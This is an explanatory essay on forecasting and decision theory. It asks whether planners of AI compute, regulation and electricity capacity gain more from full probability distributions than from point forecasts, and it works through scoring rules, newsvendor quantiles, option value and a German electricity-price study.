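# Do Probability Distributions of AI Compute and Capability Growth Lead to Better Decisions Than Point Forecasts?

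## Point forecasts, distributions and the decisions they feed

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computing power developers will use in the coming years and what the resulting systems will be able to do. Governments, electricity companies and research funders use these estimates to plan. An estimate can be a point forecast, which is a single number or date, or a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. Planners mostly receive a single date or trend line, even when the forecaster has a wide range in mind. It is an open question whether they would make better decisions with the whole distribution, and the answer depends on how people pass on and use the forecast.

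### From a compute forecast to a decision

Training compute is the computation used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the office that enforces it needs a rough estimate of how many models will exceed that threshold.

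Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of frontier AI models. They first estimated that total compute for AI work grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, from records of notable models from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4, from an outside analysis of chip supply and use. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective: (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1. To allow for error in the growth rate, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

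Compute growth is the driver in this chain, the quantity that is forecast first and then used as an input to the downstream model. Here, the downstream model converts total compute into a count of AI systems. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They let the largest single model take a random share of each year's training compute, mostly between 5% and 50%, and spread the total over model sizes in the proportions of past years. Across 1,000 runs, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 was 165. The count was below 103 in 5% of runs and above 306 in another 5%.

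The enforcing office can then decide to hire more examiners, lighten the duties for less risky models, or change the threshold. The outcome depends on both that decision and the true number of models. An office with staff for 165 models will have a backlog if 306 appear and idle examiners if 103 do.

Growth in AI compute also affects electricity planning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. An electricity company would need a different construction programme for each end of that range.

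### What the numbers in a forecast mean

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 103 is the 0.05 quantile, 165 is the 0.5 quantile or median, and 306 is the 0.95 quantile. The range from 103 to 306 is a 90% prediction interval, because 90% of the probability lies inside it. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023), which deals with the Australian market, uses a 95% interval, which runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile.

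A point forecast reduces a distribution to a single number, such as the median or the mean. If a forecaster gives equal chances to 100, 160 and 280 models, the median is 160 and the mean is 180. Both are valid summaries of the same belief, but a reader who sees only one number cannot tell whether it is the median or the mean.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, demonstrated this problem by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and comparing three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always forecast the true mean, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who knew nothing about the process, had a slightly lower average absolute error than the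 statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the mean minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median in this simulation was well below the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median had an average absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concluded that whoever requests a point forecast must either name the feature wanted (mean, median or some other quantile) or announce the scoring rule beforehand. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often come with neither.

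### Calibration and sharpness

A distribution can't be checked against a single outcome the way a point forecast can, because almost any outcome was possible under it. The standard approach, from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so over many forecasts, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

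A simulation in the same paper shows why calibration is not enough. Two imaginary weather forecasters issued 10,000 forecasts each. One used the current state of the atmosphere, and the other gave the same long-run distribution every day. Their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes respectively, but the first forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 units compared with 4.65.

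Kumar and Manning tested their own calibration by running their model for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecasts to 2028, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test years helped to set the intervals. Four of the twelve counts above fixed thresholds were also zeros, which the model could hardly have missed. About one count in ten should fall outside good 90% intervals, so intervals that contain every count may be too wide.

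### Two scores for forecasts

The pinball loss measures the error of a single quantile forecast. If ŷ is the forecast of the *q* quantile and *y* is the value that occurs, the loss is

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge \hat y\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\end{cases}$$

Suppose 200 models are above the threshold at the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median of 165 is 35 too low, so its loss is half the absolute error, 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. Their 0.95 quantile of 306 is 106 too high, but its loss is only 0.05 × 106 = 5.3 because a 0.95 quantile should be above most outcomes. If the count were 400, this quantile would be 94 too low and its loss would be 0.95 × 94 = 89.3.

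The unequal weights determine which quantile minimizes the expected loss. Raising the forecast by one unit adds 1 − *q* to the loss when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts *q* when it is above. These effects balance on average when the probability of an outcome below the forecast is *q*, which makes the forecast the *q* quantile.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution at once. For a distribution with cumulative function *F* and an outcome *y*, it is

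$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz=\mathrm{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|X-X'|$$

where *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The second form is the easier one to read: the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, less half the average distance between two draws from the forecast.

If the outcome is 220, the earlier forecast of equal chances on 100, 160 and 280 has a CRPS of 40. The three values are 120, 60 and 60 away from the outcome, an average of 80. Two random draws from the distribution also differ by 80 on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that, which gives 80 − 40 = 40. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 160 scores 60. If the outcome is exactly 160, the point forecast scores a perfect 0 and the distribution scores 20. But averaged over the three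 outcomes that the forecaster thinks equally likely, the distribution scores 40 and the point forecast 60.

The CRPS is also a proper score, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, recommend proper scores because they assess calibration and sharpness together. The CRPS did separate the two simulated weather forecasters, with scores of 0.56 and 0.78. Analysts often approximate the CRPS by adding up pinball losses. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, adds up the losses at the 99 percentiles, each with a weight of 0.02.

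### What compute and capability trends measure

Training compute is an input that is fairly easy to count, and for the most compute-intensive models it has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. It is an imperfect guide to ability, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues say this efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year, which is a wide range for such an important quantity.

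The best-known capability trend is in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 170 research and software tasks, recorded how long human professionals need for them, and estimated the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months and reached about two and a half hours. At an 80% success rate it was only 20 to 30 minutes, so the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Extrapolations also depend on the trend chosen. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that week-long projects would come within reach in the late 2020s on the long-run trend, and as early as late 2026 if a recent acceleration persisted.

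Analysts plot both trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances on the axis represent equal multiples, so 10^24 is as far from 10^25 FLOP as 10^25 is from 10^26. Growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, and tiny early models fit on the same chart as recent ones.

Planners hire staff and build power stations in ordinary units, and a logarithmic scale can hide how much forecasts differ in those units. Sarma and colleagues put compute growth at four to six times a year. On a logarithmic chart, the two ends of that range are lines with slightly different slopes, but after five years one has risen 1,024-fold and the other 7,776-fold. The starting year also matters. Bengio and colleagues say in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it could grow about 3,000-fold, which would match three and five years of fivefold growth. Uncertainty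 about growth also becomes lopsided in ordinary units. Kumar and Manning's upper limit of 306 is 141 above the median, while their lower limit of 103 is only 62 below it.

### Three meanings of "improve"

The claim that distributions improve decisions can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of test.

Accuracy is the narrowest sense in which a distribution can be better than a point forecast. A distribution of compute growth is better in this sense if feeding it into the downstream model gives a more accurate forecast of the number of regulated models, or of electricity demand, than using the central value alone. Once enough outcomes are known, a score such as the CRPS shows whether it does.

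A planner who has the distribution can choose the staffing level or power station with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. An analyst who knows the cost of each kind of error can calculate this on paper.

The claim about conduct is that an institution, such as a ministry, receives the distribution, understands it, changes its plan because of it, and ends up better off. Only observation of real decision-makers, or experiments that closely resemble their situation, can show this.

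Meteorologists have long distinguished between a forecast's quality and its value. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, described quality as how well a forecast matches what happens, and value as the benefit decision-makers get from using it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but almost never useful. Conversely, a model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots may score badly and still help a forecaster warn the public. Murphy added that value need not rise steadily with quality, at least when quality is judged by a single measure, so a better accuracy score doesn't guarantee a better decision.

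An expected value may also fail to change what decision-makers do. According to *Predictability past predictability present*, the value of a weather forecast depends partly on "our ability to take some mitigating action". An office with a hiring freeze gains nothing from learning that 306 models are possible. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts, in part because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not show them whether a given action would change that chance. They also note that no single milestone changed policy dramatically, though AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years.

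### Why the question is open

Kumar and Manning advise readers to use the full interval rather than the median. They reason, sensibly, that the median is probably too low because the database behind the forecast omits many smaller models, and that planning with the upper end in mind gives some protection against an undercount. But they did not test whether an office that follows this advice would plan any better than one that staffs for the median of 165. No known study has measured whether using the full interval improves a real decision in AI governance.

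Most of the direct tests come from weather and energy forecasting, because outcomes there arrive quickly and in large numbers. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery could score 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at one American wind farm from seven months of 2003. Kumar and Manning, by contrast, had only six data points for some of the ranges in their model. There are no resolved forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues define roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. They rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low and that of compute trends as high.

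Unlike wind forecasts, AI forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast that an event will come early may attract money and talent that bring it closer. Kumar and Manning mention a smaller version of this problem, in which firms may release fewer models above a threshold because the threshold exists. The 2028 count will partly reflect what regulators did with the forecast, so simply comparing the count with the forecast will not show whether the forecast helped.

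## When a distribution changes the best decision

Decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly when a user gains from knowing a whole distribution. It depends mostly on the user's loss function, which describes how bad each possible error would be. The distribution helps a lot under some loss functions, but a planner with one well-chosen number does just as well under others.

### A planner with a four-year deadline

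Suppose a planner must decide today how much capacity, such as electricity supply, will be ready for AI computing in four years. The planner measures both capacity and compute in multiples of today's compute. A forecaster expects compute to grow at a steady rate but is unsure of the rate. The forecaster's distribution for annual growth is normal, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in log10 units, where 1 means tenfold growth. These numbers are invented, but 0.65 means 4.5-fold growth a year, within the range of four to six that Sarma and colleagues gave.

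Growth rates in log units add up over the years. Total growth over four years is therefore normal with a mean of 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 and a standard deviation of 4 × 0.10 = 0.4. The median growth factor is 10^2.6, or about 398. The mean is a good deal higher, because the fast futures are much further above the median than the slow ones are below it:

$$\mathrm{E}[G]=10^{2.6}\times e^{(0.4\,\ln 10)^2/2}\approx 398\times 1.53\approx 608$$

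Here *G* is the growth factor. The chance that compute grows more than 1,000-fold is about 16%, since 1,000 is 10^3 and 3 is one standard deviation above 2.6.

The calculations so far apply one unknown rate to all four years. If each year's rate were drawn independently, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total would be 0.2. The mean factor would then be 443, and the chance of passing 1,000 would be about 2%. If a forecaster reports only "0.65 a year, give or take 0.10", the planner can't tell whether that chance is 16% or 2%.

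### Free information and the ideal user

The basic argument for giving people more information is a theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts to one based only on the jockey, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well.

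The decision-maker has several possible acts *A_j* and several hypotheses *H_i* about the world, and *u_ij* is the utility of act *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. A free observation will have one of the results *E_k*. The left side below is the expected utility of choosing now, and the right side is the expected utility of observing first:

$$\max_j\sum_k\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\;\le\;\sum_k\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

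The left side requires one act for every result. The right side allows a different act for each result, or the same act every time, so it can't be smaller. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever the result, so information has value only when it might change the choice.

Frank Ramsey proved a similar result before Good did, in a note that stayed in a Cambridge archive until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

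Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked more generally when one source of information is better than another for everybody, whatever they have to decide. He called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can attain any expected losses that the other's user can. He proved that this holds whenever the second source can be produced from the first by adding noise or discarding detail. In 1951 he proved the converse only for two possible states of the world, and he extended it in 1953.

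QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with two states and a signal that takes three values. The values have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Tossing a coin to replace each middle value with one of the outer values produces a coarser, two-valued signal, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and the reverse in the second. The original signal can't be recovered from the coarser one. If the states start out equally likely, the original signal can raise the probability of one of them to 86%, but the coarser signal can raise it only to 75%. A user who should act only above 80% would therefore never act on the coarser signal.

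A reader can work out the median from a distribution, but can't recover the distribution from the median unless the forecaster's distributions always have the same known shape and spread. The distribution is therefore at least as informative as the median for every user, in Blackwell's sense.

Good's theorem is about an ideal user, and real users can fall short of that ideal. The decision-maker in the theorem expects to gain, but that expectation is calculated from their own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly calibrated, the decision-maker may not actually gain.

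The decision-maker also updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, picks the act with the highest expected utility and observes without spending time or money. An official who needs a week to make sense of a distribution doesn't meet that last condition, and one who misreads it may make a worse decision than they would have without it.

Finally, the observation must not affect the events that decide whether an act succeeds. A published forecast of fast growth can break this condition by drawing in investment. A forecast can also break it by reaching the other side in a negotiation. For example, a turbine manufacturer may raise its prices if it learns that the planner fears 1,000-fold growth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" for reasons of this sort, which concern the proof's assumptions rather than its algebra.

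### When one number is enough

If the planner's loss is the squared gap between capacity *x* and the growth factor *G*, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[(x-G)^2]=(x-\mathrm{E}[G])^2+\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The variance is about 494,000 in the example, whatever capacity the planner chooses. Only the first term depends on *x*, and it is zero when the capacity equals the mean of 608. Any other distribution with a mean of 608 would lead to the same choice.

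The single number has to be the mean factor of 608, though. A planner who builds for the median of 398 adds about 44,000 to the expected loss, or 9%. Someone who knows only the average growth rate can't calculate the mean factor, because it also depends on how uncertain the rate is.

If the planner instead cares about proportional errors, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of capacity and compute, the best capacity is 10^2.6 = 398 whether the standard deviation of annual growth is 0.10 or 0.50. With this loss function, the planner can find the best capacity from the trend line alone.

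Economists call this property certainty equivalence, a term that the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit to Herbert Simon (1956). Under certain conditions, it also holds for a policymaker who acts in several periods and learns along the way. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) proves that the best action in the first period is then the one the policymaker would take if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean.

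Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give a set of conditions under which this works. The objective is quadratic, the state of the system next period is a linear function of its current state and the action taken, and the random shocks are normally distributed and enter linearly. The planner can then solve the problem in two steps, first finding the best plan for a known future and then putting the mean forecasts in place of the unknown values. The best achievable value from a starting state *y* is

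$$V(y)=-y'Py-p$$

The volatility of the shocks affects only the constant *p*, not the matrix *P*, which determines the decisions. More uncertainty therefore makes the planner worse off but doesn't change the best decision.

Bricker applies the quadratic-cost, linear-dynamics approach to a factory manager who must choose production and workforce levels while demand is uncertain. The manager can plan using expected demand.

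Planners of AI infrastructure have less reason to rely on the theorem, because it requires uncertainty to be additive, and next year's compute is this year's compute multiplied by an uncertain factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, but costs would then have to be quadratic in the logarithm of compute, which seems unlikely for electricity bills. Hansen and Sargent also found that volatility affects the decision when a planner distrusts the forecasting model and wants a plan that still works if the model is somewhat wrong.

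Planning on the mean can nearly triple the expected loss when these conditions fail. The *Certainty equivalence* notes include an example in which a quantity is usually −1 but has a small probability, taken here to be 1%, of being 99. Its mean is 0, a value that never occurs. The best action for 0 has an expected loss of 2.96, while the best action overall has an expected loss of 1.

One number is also enough when a single action is best in every plausible future. Suppose that a missing unit of capacity costs the planner three times as much as an unused one, and that the only plant sizes available are 500 and 20,000. The smaller plant is cheaper unless compute grows more than 5,375-fold, which has a chance of about 1 in 400. A very rough forecast is enough to make this choice, and a better one wouldn't change it. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering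 decisions, value an expert at zero in such a case, because the client makes the same choice whatever the expert reports.

### Curved responses

The median growth factor in the example is 398 and the mean 608, even though the median and mean of the growth *rate* are both 0.65. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For any convex function *f*, one whose graph curves upwards,

$$\mathrm{E}[f(X)]\ge f(\mathrm{E}[X])$$

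If growth is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.75 orders of magnitude per year, the growth factor over four years is either 158 or 1,000, which average 579. The average rate of 0.65 gives only 398. The average factor is higher because the fast case exceeds 398 by 602, while the slow case falls short of it by only 240.

The gap reverses when a response flattens out. If a benefit rises with the square root of compute, its expected value is 22.2, while the square root of the mean factor is 24.7. If a capability score rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, the score is a straight line in log units and there is no gap. A planner therefore needs to know the shape of the response before deciding whether the spread of the driver matters. Electricity prices, for example, have a strongly curved response because they rise steeply when supply runs short.

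Jensen's inequality is not a complete argument for using distributions, because accounting for it corrects the forecast but may not change the decision. A regulator choosing between two office buildings of the same size will have the same extra workload in either, so the correction doesn't affect the choice. A forecaster who understands the curve can also do the averaging and give the planner the single figure of 608. The planner needs more than that figure only if the best action depends on some other feature of the distribution.

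### Unequal costs of too much and too little

A distribution usually changes the best decision, because a shortage is rarely as harmful as a surplus of the same size. Operations researchers study this through the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on both unsold copies and missed sales.

Let each unit of shortage cost *s* and each unit of surplus cost *t*. These two costs do the same job as the weights *q* and 1 − *q* in the pinball loss, so the expected cost is lowest at the capacity *x* where

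$$P(G\le x)=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

If shortage costs 3 per unit and surplus costs 1, the best capacity is the 0.75 quantile, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. In the example, that quantile is 741.

| Planner builds for | Capacity | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 398 | 993 |
| The mean | 608 | 864 |
| The 0.75 quantile | 741 | 845 |

Planning for the mean instead of the median saves 129, and moving from the mean to the best capacity saves only 18 more. The second saving is small partly because the mean happens to be the 0.68 quantile of this distribution. That would be the best capacity if shortages cost 2.1 times as much as surpluses, which is not far from the ratio of 3 in this example.

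With a shortage cost of 10, the best capacity rises to 1,362, which has an expected cost of 1,663. Building for the mean would have an expected cost of 2,375, and building for the median 3,098. If surplus costs three times as much as shortage, the best capacity drops to 214. If the two cost the same, the best capacity is the median, so the usual point forecast is adequate.

Each of these planners needs only one number from the forecaster, but each needs a different one: 214, 398, 741 and 1,362. A forecaster who works for a single client, and knows what that client loses from forecast errors, could report only the right quantile. Public forecasts of AI compute go to electricity companies, regulators and research funders, and the forecaster doesn't know what each would lose from an error. The variety of these users, more than the needs of any one of them, is the best argument for publishing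 the distribution.

### Thresholds

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) used the example of a company that salts roads. Salting costs 1,000 tokens a night. If the company doesn't salt and the temperature falls below freezing, it pays a penalty that ranges from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday.

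The rule for such cases compares two expected costs. Acting costs *C* for certain. Not acting costs *L* with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pL*. The company should therefore act when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

On Saturdays this means salting when the chance of frost is above 50%, and on Wednesdays when it is above 10%. If the forecast chance is 16%, the trucks should go out on Wednesday but not on Saturday.

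Now suppose that growth above 1,000-fold would overload part of the electricity network, and that the planner can prevent the damage by reinforcing the network in advance. The chance of such growth is 16%, so reinforcement is worthwhile if it costs less than 16% of the damage. If reinforcement costs 1 and the damage would cost 20, doing nothing has an expected cost of 3.2, so reinforcing is cheaper. But the median of 398 and the mean of 608 are both well below 1,000, so a planner who treats either point forecast as certain will never reinforce, however large the damage.

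Here too, the planner needs only the probability of passing 1,000. Errors in that probability matter a great deal, but errors that leave it unchanged don't affect the decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, argue more generally that forecasts need good calibration in the region where the cost curves of two actions cross. Outside that region, one action is clearly cheaper, so a better forecast wouldn't change the decision.

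Raeth and Ludwig compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning model, using forecasts for 2021, on tasks such as deciding when to protect crops from frost. The two models had similar CRPS results for temperature, but the machine-learning model better predicted the costs of the frost decision for plants that die only at low temperatures. This advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. Raeth and Ludwig wrote the cost functions themselves and simulated an ideal user, so they tested how useful the forecasts could be rather than how farmers use them.

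### Choices that can't be undone

So far the planner has had to choose once, with no chance to revise. Planners can often learn something and adjust later, and this can change the best first step.

In the example, compute grows at a steady rate, so after one year the planner knows the rate for all four years. Suppose the planner can pay a fee today to reserve land and grid connections, and can then add capacity after the first year at an extra cost of 1 per unit. Existing capacity can't be sold or taken down, so surplus still costs 1 per unit. The planner will add capacity late at an extra cost of 1 per unit rather than accept a shortage that costs 3. In the newsvendor formula, *s* therefore falls from 3 to 1, and the best quantile from 0.75 to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

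The planner should therefore build 398 now instead of 741, and add more later if growth is fast. The expected cost is 391 before the reservation fee, compared with 845 for a planner who cannot add more later. The difference of 454 is the option value, the gain from being able to decide after learning more, and is the most the planner should pay for the reservation.

A planner who takes the median as the future also builds 398, but expects that to be exactly enough and so would refuse the reservation at any price. The expected cost of that plan is 993. Both planners build the same power station, so the difference in value comes from the contract reserving the empty land.

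The option has value here because building is irreversible and useful information arrives in time to act on it. If the planner could sell surplus capacity at full price, it would be safe to build a lot at once. If growth were so erratic that the first year was a poor guide to the next three, the planner would learn less by waiting and the reservation would be worth less. Delay can also cause harm, which the planner then has to weigh against the 454.

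### What the distribution is worth

Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs with fixed recourse*, asked when it was worth optimizing over a whole distribution. Practitioners rarely did so at the time, largely because the calculations were complex. Earlier researchers had tried to judge whether it was worthwhile by using the expected value of perfect information, and Birge proposed a different measure.

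Let *c*(*x*, *ξ*) be the cost of decision *x* when the uncertain quantity turns out to be *ξ*, and let *x̄* be the decision that would be best if *ξ* were certain to equal its mean. Three expected costs are then of interest:

$$\mathrm{WS}=\mathrm{E}\big[\min_x c(x,\xi)\big],\qquad \mathrm{RP}=\min_x \mathrm{E}\big[c(x,\xi)\big],\qquad \mathrm{EEV}=\mathrm{E}\big[c(\bar x,\xi)\big]$$

WS, for "wait and see", is the cost for a planner who learns the future before choosing. RP, for "recourse problem", is the cost of the best plan made with the distribution. EEV is the cost of planning for the mean and then living in the uncertain world. The two measures are the gaps between them:

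$$\mathrm{EVPI}=\mathrm{RP}-\mathrm{WS},\qquad \mathrm{VSS}=\mathrm{EEV}-\mathrm{RP}$$

EVPI is short for the expected value of perfect information, and VSS for the value of the stochastic solution. Neither can be negative. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) states the same result for problems where the planner maximizes profit.

The standard textbook example is a farmer who divides 500 acres among wheat, corn and sugar beet. Gamma-Opt's *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* gives the figures. Yields are equally likely to be average, 20% above average or 20% below, and any sugar beet above a quota of 6,000 tons sells at a much lower price. A farmer who plans for average yields plants 300 acres of beet, which meets the quota exactly in an average year and exceeds it in a good one. The better plan is to plant 250 acres of beet,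 which never exceeds the quota and raises expected profit from $107,240 to $108,390, so the VSS is $1,150. A farmer who knew each year's yields before planting would average $115,406, so the EVPI is $7,016.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from eliminating uncertainty, which normally takes research or better forecasting. Avriel and Williams (1970), in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, describe it as an upper limit on what any survey or investigation could be worth. The value of the stochastic solution (VSS), by contrast, is the gain from using a distribution the planner already has.

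Either the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) or the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can be much larger than the other. *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022) considers ten scenarios for commodity demand, under which the yearly cost with perfect foresight ranges from $286 million to $2,336 million. Planning for average demand has an expected cost of $1,246 million a year, compared with $1,225 million for the best plan over all ten scenarios and $1,221 million with perfect foresight. Planning for all ten scenarios instead of the average therefore saves $21 million a year (the VSS), while perfect foresight would save only another $4 million (the EVPI). Better demand forecasts would be worth little, but ignoring the spread of demand would be an expensive mistake. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019), a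 study of South Sudan, likewise warns that plans which ignore uncertainty can perform poorly even when the EVPI is low.

The compute example is the opposite case. With shortage at 3 and surplus at 1, the VSS is 864 − 845 = 18 (calculated before rounding). A planner who knew the growth rate would build exactly the right amount, with no shortage or surplus, so the EVPI is the full 845. No single capacity is a good hedge when compute may grow 150-fold or 1,500-fold. Even partial information would reduce the expected cost far more than optimizing over the existing distribution does. If the planner knew only whether growth would be above or below 0.65 a year, the best capacity would be 1,149 if growth is above that rate and 297 if it is below, and the expected cost would drop from 845 to 560.

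The VSS depends on which quantity the analyst averages. Averaging the growth factor leads to a capacity of 608 and a VSS of 18. Averaging the annual growth *rate* gives 0.65, which leads to a capacity of 398 and a VSS of 147. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) gives the usual reading, that when the VSS is small, expected values may be a good enough substitute for the distribution. But planners who read a straight line off a logarithmic chart are averaging the growth rate, so 147 is a better guide than 18 to what they lose by ignoring the distribution.

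A more serious limit of both measures is that the analyst uses the same distribution to choose the plan and to calculate its expected cost, so the VSS can never be negative. Gamma-Opt cautions that the result depends on the scenarios chosen and advises testing the plan on different ones. If the forecaster in the example overconfidently reported half the true spread, the planner would build 543 and face a true expected cost of 888, which is higher than the cost of building for the true mean.

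## Tests of distributions as model inputs

The planner in the last example had an invented distribution and a known cost function. Forecasters of electricity and water have real forecasts and know the outcomes, so they can test whether a downstream model works better with a distribution as its input than with a single number. The test closest to the question about AI concerns German electricity prices.

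### Forecasting German electricity prices

On the German day-ahead market, traders agree a price for each hour of the next day. The price depends heavily on residual load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar supply. Other power stations have to cover residual load, and the most expensive ones run only when it is high, so the price rises more and more steeply as residual load increases. Residual load also varies widely. Renewables covered 95% of German demand on 29 December 2023 but less than 7% on 30 November.

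Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, use an illustrative supply curve to explain why a point forecast of residual load may not be enough. On their curve, a residual load of exactly 30 gigawatts leads to a price of 92 euros per megawatt-hour. If residual load instead follows a distribution centred on 30 gigawatts, the expected price is about 122 euros. This is another example of Jensen's inequality, because a shortfall in wind raises the price far more than an equal surplus lowers it.

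To test the idea on the real market, they needed distributions of load, wind and solar, and the public data contain only point forecasts. They built the distributions from the forecasts and errors of the previous 364 days, in three ways. Historical simulation adds a quantile of the past errors to the new point forecast. If one error in ten was above 3 gigawatts, the 0.9 quantile for tomorrow is the point forecast plus 3. Conformal prediction does much the same but ignores the sign of the errors, which makes the intervals symmetric. Quantile regression fits a separate line for each quantile by minimising the pinball loss:

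$$\hat Q_q = a_q + b_q\,\hat x$$

Here *x̂* is the point forecast and *Q̂_q* is the forecast of the *q* quantile. The slopes can differ between quantiles, so the interval can be wider on a windy day than on a calm one.

Uniejewski and Ziel then added between 5 and 201 of these quantiles to two existing linear regression models of price. The smaller model has about 20 inputs, including recent prices, fuel and carbon prices, the day of the week, and the point forecasts of load, wind and solar for the hour in question. The larger one has 205, because it includes prices and point forecasts for all 24 hours. Both models already contain the point forecasts, so the test measures what a distribution adds to those forecasts. To limit overfitting in models with up to 808 inputs, they estimated the coefficients with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them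 to exactly zero.

They also included a control, because quantiles might help merely by letting a linear model fit a nonlinear relationship. The control adds inputs that also allow this but do not depend on forecast errors. Each input is the point forecast, with values below a certain level raised to that level.

For every day of the test, they fitted the price models to the previous 728 days and forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices. The test ran for 2,195 days, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023, or more than 52,000 hourly prices. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), in euros per megawatt-hour, for models with 201 added inputs for residual load.

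| Added inputs | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.86 | 24.17 |
| Historical simulation | 26.63 | 24.15 |
| Conformal prediction | 26.64 | 24.15 |
| Control with no distribution | 25.67 | 23.93 |
| Quantile regression | 23.92 | 22.75 |

Quantile regression reduced the error by 5.9% in the larger model and 10.9% in the smaller one. The smaller model with these quantiles did slightly better than the larger model without them. The largest reduction among the 392 models was from 26.86 to 23.52. Uniejewski and Ziel report this as 13.3% because they calculate percentages from logarithms, but the ordinary percentage reduction is 12.4%.

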